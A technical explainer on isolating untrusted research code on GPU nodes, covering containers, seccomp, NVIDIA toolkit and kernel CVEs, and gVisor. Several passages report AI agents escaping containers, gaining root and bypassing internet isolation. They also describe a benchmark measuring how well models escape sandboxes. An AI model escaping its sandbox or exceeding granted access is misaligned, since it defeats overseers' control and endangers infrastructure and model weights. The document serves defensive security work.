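# Sandboxed runtimes for untrusted experiment code on GPU nodes

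## Why experiment code on a GPU node needs containing

A sandbox is a boundary around a program that is meant to hold even if the program is hostile. AI developers need sandboxes because their researchers constantly run new code on GPU nodes, which are servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. These servers often store access tokens and private datasets, and sometimes the weights of unreleased models, the numbers from training that make up the finished model. An escape occurs when code defeats the boundary and gains control outside its sandbox.

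Several kinds of runtime, the software that starts a job and sets its limits, can contain such code. An ordinary container is a group of processes with a private view of the system and limits on resources, running on the same kernel (the core of the operating system) as everything else on the machine. gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a program between the job and that kernel to answer the job's requests. Kata Containers and Firecracker use microVMs, small virtual machines each with its own kernel. All of these were developed for ordinary server software, which needs a processor, some memory and a network connection. An AI experiment also needs GPUs and very fast network cards, and connecting them opens a path through the boundary to complicated drivers and hardware.

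### The parts of a GPU node

NVIDIA's DGX B300 server has a typical layout. Two Intel processors (CPUs) with 2 TB of memory run the operating system and the researcher's Python code. Eight GPUs do the heavy arithmetic, each with 288 GB of memory, or about 2.3 TB in all. They exchange data over fast connections called NVLink. Eight network cards, each running at 800 gigabits per second, attach directly to the GPUs. At full speed, they could together send everything in GPU memory to other machines in about three seconds. Two more cards connect the node to storage and management networks.

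The server comes with a version of Ubuntu Linux, NVIDIA's GPU driver, the Docker container software and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which makes GPUs available inside containers. The host is this machine and the Linux system running directly on it. Some newer machines are built differently. NVIDIA's DGX GB300, for example, fills a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, but the eight-GPU server is easier to reason about.

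Large jobs run across many nodes. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes a design for clusters built in units of 64 DGX B300 systems. One network carries traffic between the nodes' GPUs, another connects to shared high-speed storage, and a third provides internet access and users' home directories. A fourth connects the small controllers that administrators use to manage each node remotely, and users should have no physical way to reach it. A scheduler such as Slurm or Kubernetes keeps the queue of jobs and assigns each one to nodes with free GPUs, where a local agent starts it.

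Different people's jobs share storage and networks, and sometimes a node. NVIDIA supports several teams on one SuperPOD but does not currently support multitenancy, in which customers who have no reason to trust one another share a cluster. An operator who wants jobs separated well enough for such customers has to add that separation.

### How a program reaches the hardware

A CPU runs code in at least two modes. Linux Kernel Labs' *Introduction* explains that code in kernel mode can fully control the CPU, while code in user mode is restricted and cannot directly access the kernel's memory. A Python script runs in user mode. To open a file, it makes a system call, which switches the CPU to kernel mode. Kernel code checks whether the process has permission and, if it does, opens the file. The CPU then switches back to user mode.

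A driver is the code that operates a particular device, and on Linux it usually runs inside the kernel. The Linux kernel is monolithic, so no access protection separates its parts, and a flaw in one driver can expose everything the kernel controls. This matters a great deal on a GPU node because the GPU driver is large and every program that uses a GPU depends on it.

Programs send commands to drivers mostly through ioctl, a system call for device-specific requests. Each call specifies a device, a command number and usually a pointer to data whose layout depends on the driver. The Linux kernel documentation's *ioctl based interfaces* warns that these commands are very easy to define incorrectly and hard to fix later without breaking existing applications. It describes, for example, drivers that copy a data structure back to the program without first clearing it, which leaks leftover kernel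 memory that can help an attacker. A job's attack surface is the interfaces and code that hostile input can reach. The system calls and ioctl commands open to the job, together with the kernel code behind them, form a large part of it.

A GPU or network card can also read and write main memory without the CPU copying the data, which is called direct memory access (DMA). DMA is fast, but it bypasses the protection that the CPU applies to programs, so a device working with the wrong address could overwrite the kernel. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO*, a guide to giving programs and virtual machines direct use of devices, describes DMA as by far the most critical point for security. The main defence is an IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory a device can reach.

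A hypervisor adds another layer, dividing one physical machine into virtual machines that each have their own operating system. The US standards agency NIST says the hypervisor is responsible for isolating the virtual machines from one another and mediating their access to physical resources. Some processors have a mode for the hypervisor that is more privileged than kernel mode.

A container and a virtual machine can both look like a separate computer from the inside, but they differ in which kernel handles a system call. In an ordinary container, the host's kernel handles it and uses features such as namespaces and seccomp to restrict what the job can see and request. In a virtual machine, the guest's own kernel handles it, and a program that takes over that kernel must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host.

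### Why trusted researchers submit untrusted code

"Untrusted" describes the code, regardless of who submitted it. Even a careful researcher may write two hundred lines that import hundreds of packages nobody on the team has read.

On 30 April 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a popular library for organising training code, on PyPI, the public index that most Python users install packages from. The maintainers' advisory, OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), describes functionality consistent with harvesting credentials. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that the attackers first compromised the publisher's account and that their code also published infected package versions. A researcher who installed either malicious version of PyTorch Lightning for a training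 job would have run the attackers' code with all of that job's access.

LiteLLM, a library for calling models from many providers, suffered a similar attack in October. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) connects the credential theft to Python start-up hooks, code that Python runs each time it starts. Such a hook can run even when a script never uses the library, so reviewing the script line by line will not reveal it.

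Model files can also carry code. A file in pickle, a Python format for saving objects, can execute arbitrary code when a program loads it. Perot (2023) wrote in *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor* that most models then available online used this format, and that loading one could be risky even with trustworthy software. The safetensors format, which Stable Diffusion already used, is safer.

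Someone who steals a researcher's account can submit jobs that look exactly like that researcher's own. Stolen credentials can also defeat approval, the usual safeguard against a bad change. Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that the LiteLLM attackers used compromised GitHub access tokens both to push the malicious packages and to approve them.

A malicious insider doesn't need to steal an account, and may already know where the weights are and which jobs attract little attention. In describing its security for government partnerships, OpenAI lists insider threats and the supply chain among the risks it invests in defending against.

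Models now write much of the code that runs in research clusters, often with no person reading it first. This code can be dangerous even when its author isn't malicious. In a July 2026 talk reported by The Stack, Abhishek Bhardwaj, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, warned that a model might try to gain root (full administrator control) on a machine because it was too eager to help. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in the same month, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity evaluations got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure.

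### What an attacker can gain

Credentials are a useful target for attackers who do not know whose machines they will reach. A poisoned package may be installed on thousands of computers, and a token from any of them can give access to storage, code repositories or cloud accounts. Both 2026 package attacks targeted credentials.

Weights are more likely to attract someone with a particular target, such as a competitor or a foreign intelligence service working through an insider or a stolen account. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) calls protecting unreleased weights paramount. Weights are files, so a thief can copy the result of an expensive training run and nothing appears to be missing.

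Other jobs' data includes colleagues' datasets and results, as well as the training methods that OpenAI calls algorithmic secrets. An insider may know which of these to look for. Code that a model writes during an evaluation may instead search for the test answers, if another job or a shared folder holds them.

Control of the host is valuable to every kind of attacker, mostly because it makes the other three targets easier to reach. On an ordinary node, code with kernel privileges can read the memory of every process, take the credentials of the scheduler's agent and open any storage that the node can reach. In its summary of Bhardwaj's talk, the host conference, AI Engineer, describes the security concern for research sandboxes as protecting both infrastructure and model weights.

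### An example job

Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune a language model, which means continuing to train an existing model on new examples. The job has:

- a short Python script with a long list of third-party packages
- all eight GPUs of a node
- a dataset on shared storage, with a folder there for results
- the base model's weights, mounted read-only
- a service-account token, a credential that identifies the job itself, as opposed to the researcher, to other services in the cluster
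- RDMA network cards, which move data between the memories of different machines without the kernel handling each transfer, so that copies of the script on several nodes can train one model together.

The job needs each of these to do its work, so a runtime cannot make it safe simply by taking them away. The token, the files and the network routes are granted access, meaning that the operator deliberately gives them to the job, which can misuse them without escaping the sandbox. If one of the packages is malicious, its code can normally use them as freely as the researcher's script can. The read-only setting stops the job from altering the base model but not from copying the weights.

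### Host control, other jobs and granted access

The example job is safely contained only if its code cannot take control of the host, reach other jobs, or misuse the access it has been granted. A runtime can protect well against one of these risks and make no difference to another, so each needs to be assessed separately rather than asking only whether the sandbox is secure.

To take control of the host, code usually has to exploit a flaw in software it can reach, such as the kernel, the GPU driver or the runtime itself. The choice between a container, gVisor and a microVM matters most for this risk, because it changes how much of that software the code can reach.

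An attacker may not need such a flaw to reach other jobs. The example job takes all eight GPUs, but jobs that need only CPUs may be running beside it, another job will use the same GPUs afterwards, and the RDMA network and shared storage connect the node to the rest of the cluster. A malicious package could save a Pickle file in a shared folder, and the attacker's code would run in a colleague's job when that job loaded the file, even if both kernels worked correctly.

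Misusing granted access can be even simpler. The package reads the weights and sends them out over a network route that the job is allowed to use. Even a flawless virtual machine would not prevent this, because the code never escapes it. The remedies are narrower permissions and stricter network rules.

A token with too many permissions is harder to classify. If it lets the job start a second one through the scheduler with administrator privileges on the node, the attacker gains control of the host without breaking through any boundary. The result is the same as an escape, but the fault is in the permissions, so a stronger runtime would not prevent it.

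In 2024, OpenAI described several defences for its research workloads, which ran under Kubernetes on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It used gVisor "for some higher-risk tasks" but did not specify which. The wording suggests that most jobs ran in ordinary containers. Network rules blocked outgoing connections except to approved destinations, and key management services stored secrets. Access to storage containing model weights required approval from several people and expired after a set period.

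That description is now out of date. In the July 2026 talk that The Stack covered, Bhardwaj argued for microVMs over containers and gVisor for agents that run untrusted code. By August, the company required stronger isolation for model-generated and other untrusted code, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

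## What a container isolates and what it shares with the host

A container is a group of ordinary host processes to which a runtime such as Docker has given a private view of the system and resource limits. The Linux kernel has no single container object, so the runtime combines several separate kernel features, and the job will usually run just as well if the operator leaves one of them out. When the example fine-tuning job runs in a container, an administrator on the host can see its Python processes in the normal process list.

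The job's files come from a container image, which packages a small file system (Python, PyTorch and perhaps the script itself) with default settings for the processes that will run in it. Whoever builds the image chooses both the files and the default settings.

### Namespaces and cgroups

The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* defines a namespace as a wrapper around a global resource that makes the processes inside appear to have their own copy. Linux has eight types, which cover process IDs, mount points, network devices and ports, user and group IDs, the hostname, some channels for messages between processes, clocks, and the root of the cgroup hierarchy. A separate process ID namespace prevents the example job from listing or stopping a colleague's processes, and a separate mount namespace limits it to the files in its image and the folders that the operator has added.

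A container shares with the host anything that has no namespace. That includes the kernel's own memory, its drivers and the page cache, which holds copies of recently used file contents in main memory. Two containers built on the same image can read the same cached copies of its files.

Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much CPU time and memory a group of processes can use and how many processes it can start. If the fine-tuning script leaks memory, it hits its own limit before it exhausts the node. These limits help against accidents and jobs that use more than their share, but they are not a security boundary, because a job allowed 200 GB of memory can exploit a kernel flaw with a few megabytes. Cgroups do have one access control, a list of the devices a container may open, which applies to GPUs.

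### Root inside a container

Linux traditionally gave one user, root, every administrative power. Capabilities split those powers so that a process can hold some without the rest. For example, CAP_NET_ADMIN covers network configuration, and CAP_SYS_MODULE covers loading code into the kernel. Container runtimes normally withhold the most dangerous capabilities, so root in an ordinary container can install packages but cannot load a driver. A "privileged" container keeps all of them and can also open the host's devices, which leaves very little isolation between its root user and the host.

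The kernel identifies users by number, and root is number 0. Without a user namespace, a process running as root in a container is also user 0 on the host. If that process breaks out of the container, it is root on the host (Kubernetes, 2026).

A user namespace separates user IDs in a container from those on the host. Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* describes how each pod, the scheduler's unit of one or more containers, gets its own range of unprivileged user IDs on the host. Root in the pod is therefore an unprivileged user on the host, and its capabilities apply only inside the namespace, so CAP_SYS_MODULE, for instance, has no effect.

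User namespaces became stable in Kubernetes in April 2026, but they have to be enabled for each pod, and operators of GPU clusters have reasons not to do so. Pods with user namespaces cannot mount NFS volumes, a common form of shared storage, or use the host's network directly, which some operators allow for speed.

Root on the host still has to use system calls, nearly all of which the kernel permits, whereas code that controls the kernel can rewrite the records that determine who is root and which namespace a process belongs to. A user namespace can therefore stop an escape that depends on a permission check, but it does much less against an attacker who can write to kernel memory.

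User namespaces can also expose more of the kernel to attack. Since Linux 3.8, a process has needed no privilege to create one. Inside it, the process can act as administrator of a new private network and so reach kernel networking code that would otherwise be off limits. An operator can run a job in a user namespace and block the system calls it would need to create more of them.

### Seccomp

To block system calls, the runtime attaches a seccomp filter to the job's processes, and the kernel checks each call's number and arguments against it. Zhan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation*, report that Docker blocks only about 50 calls by default and allows more than 250. They built tighter filters by analysing which calls each program needs, and these protected each program from about 71 known vulnerabilities on average.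 Such filters are poorly suited to experiment code because its packages change constantly, and a filter that omits one rarely used call could crash a training run hours after it starts.

A seccomp filter cannot follow pointers, so if an argument is the address of a data structure, the filter can check the address but not the data stored there. Most ioctl commands pass their data this way, so a filter can allow or refuse a particular command number but cannot detect a malformed request.

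### How a container gets a GPU

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects a container to the GPUs by adding device files and driver libraries to it.

Programs communicate with a driver through device files. *Container NVIDIA GPU* lists the device files in a container with four GPUs: one for each GPU, one for general control of the driver and two for the driver's memory manager. The container's cgroup must allow access to each of them. A program that opens a device file can send ioctl commands to the driver, which runs in the host's kernel.

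Most programs don't write those commands. They call NVIDIA's libraries, such as libcuda.so, which must be compatible with the host's driver. An image's builder cannot know which driver the host will have, so the toolkit mounts the host's copies of the libraries into the container. One host driver can then serve every container, as the guide *NVIDIA Container Toolkit* explains. The libraries add little risk because they run with the job's own privileges. A hostile program can bypass them and send its own commands.

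NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes how these files get into place before the job starts. Docker calls NVIDIA's runtime, a thin wrapper around runc, which is the low-level program that creates containers for Docker, Podman and Kubernetes. The wrapper adds a hook, an extra program that runc runs after creating the container. The hook receives the container's configuration from runc, works out which GPUs the job requested, and calls another tool to add them.

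This code runs on the host with high privilege, because a container cannot give itself devices. According to NVIDIA, the wrapper in the toolkit's older "legacy" mode adds the hook to every container it creates, and the hook then checks whether the job requested a GPU. A CPU-only job can therefore trigger the hook too.

Since version 1.18.0, the toolkit has used the Container Device Interface (CDI) by default. CDI is a standard format for listing the devices and files that a runtime should add to a container. NVIDIA's *Support for Container Device Interface* says CDI works better with rootless containers, which an ordinary user can start without root on the host. According to NVIDIA, a CDI file can still make the runtime run command-line tools during set-up, so the switch to CDI has not eliminated privileged set-up code.

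Adding a GPU widens the attack surface in two ways. While the container starts, privileged host code processes an image that an attacker may have built. While it runs, the job can send commands to a large driver in the host's kernel. A user namespace doesn't block this access to the driver, because ordinary users need to open GPU devices to do their work.

### Flaws in the GPU set-up code

The set-up code can itself be vulnerable. One example is CVE-2025-23266, which researchers from the cloud security company Wiz reported to NVIDIA in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces the vulnerability to a hook that ran as a privileged process on the host but inherited environment variables from the container image. An image's author could use those variables to influence which code the hook loaded and ran as root on the host.

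This did not require corrupting memory or exploiting a kernel flaw. The standard for container runtimes lets hooks of this type inherit an image's settings unless configured otherwise. The mistake was letting privileged code use settings that a stranger could have written. MITRE (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.0 out of 10 and classifies it as an untrusted search path.

The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, although those before 1.17.5 were vulnerable only in CDI mode. It also affected versions up to 25.3.0 of the GPU Operator, which manages NVIDIA's software on Kubernetes nodes. TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* reports that NVIDIA fixed the flaw in toolkit 1.17.8 and GPU Operator 25.3.1. Administrators who could not upgrade immediately could disable the hook.

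The hook that Wiz could exploit was fairly new. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 1.17.4 stopped mounting certain CUDA compatibility libraries from the container by default, and version 1.17.5 restored the feature through this hook.

The flaw's severity depends on who can start containers. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* rates it Important, one step below Critical, mainly because an attacker needs local access and some privileges in a container environment. Those requirements are a real obstacle at a company whose servers run only its own images. On a research cluster, however, every user can start containers, and so can anyone who steals a user's account. EGI, a federation of research computing centres, took a stricter view, and its *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025) gave sites one week to patch the toolkit, remove it or apply a mitigation.

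A malicious Python package inside the example job runs after the hook has finished, too late to change the settings that the hook inherited. The package would instead need to start a second container from an image the attacker chose, which it could do if the job's service-account token allows it to submit jobs.

Three other toolkit flaws are race conditions, in which an attacker swaps a file after a program has checked it but before the program uses it. CVE-2024-0132 could give a specially made image access to the host's file system, according to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities. CVE-2025-23359 bypassed NVIDIA's first fix for that flaw. The most recent, CVE-2026-24260, was published on 1 July with a severity of 8.5 (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-24260*, 2026). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists the affected versions and the fix.

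| Flaw | Kind of mistake | Toolkit versions affected | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Race between check and use | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | The same race, after an incomplete repair | Up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Privileged hook used settings from the image | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Race between check and use | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

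Switching modes would not have avoided all of these vulnerabilities. CDI users were safe from CVE-2024-0132, but on versions before 1.17.5 only they were exposed to CVE-2025-23266. NVIDIA has gradually restricted what the set-up code accepts from a container and what it can access. For example, version 1.17.7 moved another hook into isolated namespaces.

### Flaws in runc

Containers without GPUs also depend on privileged set-up code, because runc normally runs as root. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, announced three runc flaws on 5 November 2025, each with a severity of 7.3. In all three, an attacker who controlled how a container's files were mounted could swap files while runc was preparing the container, so that runc acted on a sensitive kernel control file instead of the harmless file it was meant to use.

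CVE-2025-31133 and CVE-2025-52881 affect every known version of runc, and CVE-2025-52565 goes back to 1.0.0-rc3. Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 fix all three. Sarai, who works on containers at SUSE, said the mistakes behind these flaws were very easy to make and reported that two other runtimes, crun and youki, appeared to have similar flaws.

Using a user namespace or running the job as an ordinary user blocks attacks through CVE-2025-31133 and CVE-2025-52565, because the process no longer has permission to write to the control files. AppArmor and SELinux, kernel modules that enforce an administrator's rules about what each program may do, are less dependable because CVE-2025-52881 can prevent runc from applying their restrictions to the container.

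For CVE-2025-52881, Sarai recommended rootless containers, in which runc also has reduced privileges. Kubernetes is moving slowly in this direction. In September 2026, a mode that runs the node's own Kubernetes components without root on the host reached beta (Kubernetes, 2026), though it can break some network and storage plug-ins.

The attacks also require a malicious image or mount configuration. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, says in *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) that the risk is much lower where operators run only a controlled set of hardened images. Researchers often build their own images, so an AI developer would have to restrict this to get the same protection.

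### Flaws in the shared kernel

An attacker who finds a flaw in the kernel may not need a special image. Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw in the kernel's encryption interface, let an unprivileged user alter the cached copy of any file the user could read. It dates back to Linux 4.14, from 2017. University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) credits its discovery to a researcher at the security company Theori, with help from AI.

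The Linux kernel's developers had a fix for Copy Fail by 1 April 2026, four weeks before the vulnerability's public disclosure on 29 April. A working exploit appeared within a day, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*. Many Linux distributions had not yet shipped the fix, so even a diligent operator might have had no patched kernel to install.

Containers share the host's page cache, so a change made in one container can show up on the host and in other containers that use the same file (Docker, 2026). Docker's default seccomp filter allowed the interface that the Copy.Fail exploit needed. Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* notes that the strictest of Kubernetes' standard pod policies also allowed it.

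Docker tried to block the exploit with seccomp, which cannot read arguments stored behind a pointer. An older system call stored its arguments that way and could reach the same interface, so Docker Engine 29.4.2 blocked the whole call. This broke networking for many 32-bit programs. Version 29.4.3 allowed the call again and instead used AppArmor and SELinux, which can block the connection when the kernel creates it, whichever call requested it. On hosts running neither module, the exploit could still use the older call until the operator updated the kernel.

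A rootless container did better in a test described in dragonsreach.it's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026). The test ran the exploit against the rootless Podman set-up on the GNOME project's build machines, and the kernel blocked its attempt to become root on the host. But a rootless container's user namespace does not give it a separate page cache, so an attacker who fails to take over the host could still tamper with files that a colleague's container is using.

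Another flaw that year, CVE-2026-53362, came from a missing bounds check in the kernel's IPv6 networking code. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) warns that an attacker could build on it to read and write kernel memory, bypass SELinux and escape to the host as root. Red Hat released a fix for Enterprise Linux 10.2 on 2 July. The University of Wisconsin–Madison lists fixed versions for five series of the main kernel, from 6.1.177 to 7.1.3.

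On 19 July, AI agents at OpenAI used this flaw to escape a container and gain root on a worker node, from which they could move to connected systems. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems* reports that the agents noticed the machine's kernel had a recently published vulnerability, then found and adapted a public exploit.

CVE-2026-23111 came from a single inverted check in the kernel's packet-filtering code. Kernel developers fixed the flaw in February 2026, and researchers published working exploits in April and June, according to The Hacker News (2026). Unprivileged user namespaces make this flaw and CVE-2026-53362 easier to reach. Red Hat's temporary workaround for CVE-2026-53362 was to disable user namespaces, but that also disables rootless Podman, which had worked as a defence against Copy Fail.

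Many Linux privilege escalation flaws were reported in 2026. In May, Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-003 Networking subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) covered Dirty Frag, a group of networking flaws that could give a local user root access. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists nine vulnerabilities dated between mid-May and early July 2026. All nine have public exploit code, and two have known attacks.

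### Whether a container is a security boundary

Security engineers often say that containers are not a security boundary. They usually argue that containers share the host's kernel, that hostile code can reach exploitable flaws in that kernel or in the privileged code that sets up containers, and that attackers will use such a flaw before the operator fixes it.

Containers share the host's kernel, and hardening doesn't change that. The flaws of 2025 and 2026 leave little doubt that hostile code can reach exploitable mistakes. But a history of flaws isn't enough to rule out a boundary, because it would rule out virtual machines too. Januscape, an entry in the Wisconsin tracker, is an escape flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. The case against containers is stronger because a job inside one can call so much of the host's kernel directly, which gVisor and microVMs largely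 prevent.

Attackers exploit some kernel flaws before operators can patch them and others well after a fix is released. Copy Fail had a public exploit before many operators could get a patch. Prompt patching would have stopped other attacks. OpenAI's agents used CVE-2026-53362 more than two weeks after Red Hat's first fix, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned in June, in *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026), that attackers were escaping from containers through a cgroups flaw with a fix from 2022.

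Installing a new kernel usually requires a reboot, which interrupts any training run on the node. A rushed update can also introduce new problems. Ubuntu's update for the November 2025 runc flaws caused regressions that a later update, *USN-7851-2* (2025), corrected.

Defenders of containers argue that many escapes depend on poor configuration. A hardened container runs as an ordinary user in its own user namespace, with few capabilities, a strict seccomp filter and no access to the host's control interfaces. The Kubernetes project says that several vulnerabilities rated high or critical were not exploitable with user namespaces active. The runc flaws and the GNOME test are consistent with this.

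Experiments with AI models also show how much configuration matters. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models given a command line inside a container could read a file on the host. The host was itself a virtual machine, so a successful escape did no harm. The 18 tasks ranged from simple misconfigurations, such as privileged mode or a writable host folder, to kernel flaws.

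The leading models in the original tests easily escaped containers in tasks that would take a security professional less than half an hour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at the middle of five difficulty levels, and no model solved any task at the top two. Many attempts cost about a dollar. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, saturated the benchmark. Every task included a known vulnerability, so the results are weak evidence about fully patched containers, but they suggest that an operator can no longer assume that a known weakness is too hard to exploit.

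Containers do provide some security, so the slogan is too strong if it means they provide none. A well-configured container keeps a buggy script from deleting a colleague's files, and a poisoned package that searches the disk for passwords will find only what is in the image or what the operator has mounted. But a container may provide almost no protection against an attacker with a working kernel exploit. Wiz more accurately says that containers are not a strong barrier and that operators should not rely on them alone to isolate customers from one another. Sarai reports that the maintainers of LXC, an older container system, consider containers without user namespaces fundamentally insecure and do not treat escapes from them as security bugs.

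Even a hardened container on a GPU node exposes the host's GPU driver to the job, a risk that ordinary servers without GPUs don't have. An operator could run the example job as an unprivileged user, remove all its capabilities and vet its image, but the job would still have to open the GPU device files. Its ioctl commands would go straight to NVIDIA's driver in the host's kernel, and a serious enough flaw there could give an attacker control of the node despite the other restrictions.

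## gVisor: a kernel in user space

gVisor puts a program called an application kernel between the job and the host kernel. It runs on the host as a user-mode process with few privileges, but it handles the job's system calls and behaves like Linux to the job. Google released gVisor in 2018 and is now donating it to CNCF. Perot and Chen (2026), in *gVisor is being donated to CNCF*, list OpenAI and Anthropic among gVisor's users, so OpenAI has apparently kept using it even though Bhardwaj argued for microVMs in July.

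gVisor's runtime, runsc, replaces runc under Docker or Kubernetes. The example fine-tuning job can therefore keep its container image.

### The Sentry

gVisor's developers call the application kernel the Sentry. They wrote it from scratch in the Go programming language, with its own memory management, file systems, network stack and process table.

In the simplest example from gVisor's introduction for security researchers, a process requests its own ID. The Sentry looks up the ID in its process table and returns it without making any host system call. The host has no matching entry, so an administrator who lists the host's processes will not see the job's Python processes, although they would with an ordinary container.

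Other requests require the Sentry to call the host kernel. For example, when one process in the sandbox waits for data from another, the Sentry may use a host call to pause a thread until the data arrives. The job triggers that call, but the Sentry's code determines which call to make and with what arguments.

A job can use only the Linux features that the Sentry implements, and the developers deliberately leave out many specialised ones. This breaks some programs but gives hostile code less to attack.

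### How a job reads a file

Suppose the training script opens a file in its dataset folder and reads from it. With gVisor's default settings, this happens in five steps:

1. Before the job starts, a separate host process called the Gofer gathers the job's image and mounted folders into a private directory tree. It gives the Sentry a file descriptor, which is a handle to an open file or directory, for each mount.
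2. The script makes a system call to open the file. gVisor intercepts the call and passes it to the Sentry.
3. The Sentry works out which mount holds the file and makes its own call to the host kernel, starting from the Gofer's descriptor for that mount.
4. The host kernel opens the file and returns a descriptor to the Sentry. The Sentry keeps it and gives the script a descriptor from its own table.
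5. The script asks to read. The Sentry reads from the host file, puts the data in the script's memory and lets the script continue.

This arrangement is called directfs. In the original design, the Gofer opened every file on the Sentry's behalf. Ranjan (2023), in *Faster filesystem access with Directfs*, explains that Google built the Gofer for remote file systems, to keep their credentials out of a process that hostile code might take over. For local files, the constant messages between the two processes mostly wasted time.

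With directfs, the seccomp filter has to let the Sentry open files, and the Sentry gains capabilities that override ordinary file permissions. To limit this added power, the filter blocks the Sentry from following symbolic links, and the Sentry receives no descriptors for host directories outside the job's mounts. Ranjan acknowledges that the design relies less on system call filters and more on Linux's own file-system isolation.

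If an operator turns directfs off, the Sentry runs with a stricter filter and fewer capabilities, and sends its file requests to the Gofer, according to gVisor's *Filesystem*. gVisor's general overview still describes a Sentry that cannot open files, which is true only in this stricter mode. An operator can also pack read-only files, such as a fixed dataset, into an EROFS image, which the Sentry maps into its memory and reads without calling the host's file system.

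### What still reaches the host kernel

gVisor's *Security Model* lists what the Sentry may ask of the host. Besides working with files, it can synchronise threads, set timers, manage signals, and copy or close descriptors. It also exchanges network packets with a virtual Ethernet device. The job can open a network connection even though the Sentry's filter forbids the Sentry to do so on the host, because gVisor's own network stack builds the packets.

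Some settings add to this list. With host networking, the Sentry can create sockets in the host kernel, which again exposes the host's networking code to the job. Several of the 2026 container escapes began in that code.

GPUs are another exception. The developers generally do not pass specialised device commands through to the host, but a GPU job cannot run without them. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* confirms that gVisor relays GPU driver operations to the host's driver.

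### Three ways to intercept a system call

gVisor has to stop each of the job's system calls before the host kernel carries it out. It has had three ways of doing this, which its developers call platforms.

Systrap, the default since mid-2023, uses a seccomp filter that makes the kernel send a signal to the thread that made a system call, instead of refusing the call. A signal handler installed by gVisor then writes the request into memory shared with the Sentry, which handles the call and returns the result.

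Sending a signal for every system call is slow. *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) describes a shortcut for x86 processors, in which gVisor overwrites a common pair of instructions for making a system call with a jump to code that contacts the Sentry directly. Security does not depend on the shortcut, because the filter still catches system calls that hostile code makes in other ways.

The KVM platform uses the processor's virtualization hardware, and the Sentry acts as both the guest's kernel and the virtual machine monitor (VMM), the host program that sets up a virtual machine. The third platform, ptrace, uses a Linux debugging facility to stop the program at each system call.

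| Platform | What it needs | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Systrap | Linux with seccomp; no hardware virtualization | Virtual machines, and hosts without virtualization support |
| KVM | Virtualization hardware and access to the host's KVM device | Physical machines, where it is usually fastest |
| ptrace | Almost any Linux machine | Slow and no longer supported; the developers expect to remove it |

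Many rented GPU nodes are already virtual machines, so running the KVM platform on them requires nested virtualization, meaning a virtual machine inside another, which some providers do not offer. gVisor's *Changing Platforms* advises against nested virtualization in production because it performs poorly and has a history of security problems. A recent one is CVE-2026-99312, a KVM flaw on AMD hosts with nested virtualization. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers used it to read 127 GB of a DigitalOcean host's memory from inside a guest.

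Systrap avoids nested virtualization, but the provider's virtual machine does not make up for a weak sandbox inside it. An attacker who escapes gVisor on a rented node controls that virtual machine, including any credentials and weights stored there, without having to attack the provider's hypervisor.

### Filters, virtual machines and language sandboxes

gVisor uses seccomp, but it is not a seccomp filter. When a filter allows a call from an ordinary container, the host kernel runs it with the arguments that the job supplied. gVisor uses filters to intercept the job's calls and to limit the Sentry's own. The Sentry's needs are known in advance, so the operator does not have to adjust the filter whenever a researcher imports a new package, as they would with the tailored filters that Zhan and colleagues built.

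gVisor is not a virtual machine, even on the KVM platform, though both put a second kernel between the job and the host. In a virtual machine, that kernel uses virtual disks and network cards provided by a VMM. gVisor's kernel, the Sentry, emulates no hardware and makes host system calls instead, so it can take memory from the host and return it as an ordinary process does.

Even within the gVisor project, people disagree about which design is safer. The project's introduction for security researchers calls virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, while Perot and Chen claim "empirically-equivalent security" for gVisor. Virtual machines have failed too. In October 2026, a Linux kernel flaw let a guest read host memory in live sandboxes at the cloud company Vercel, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026).

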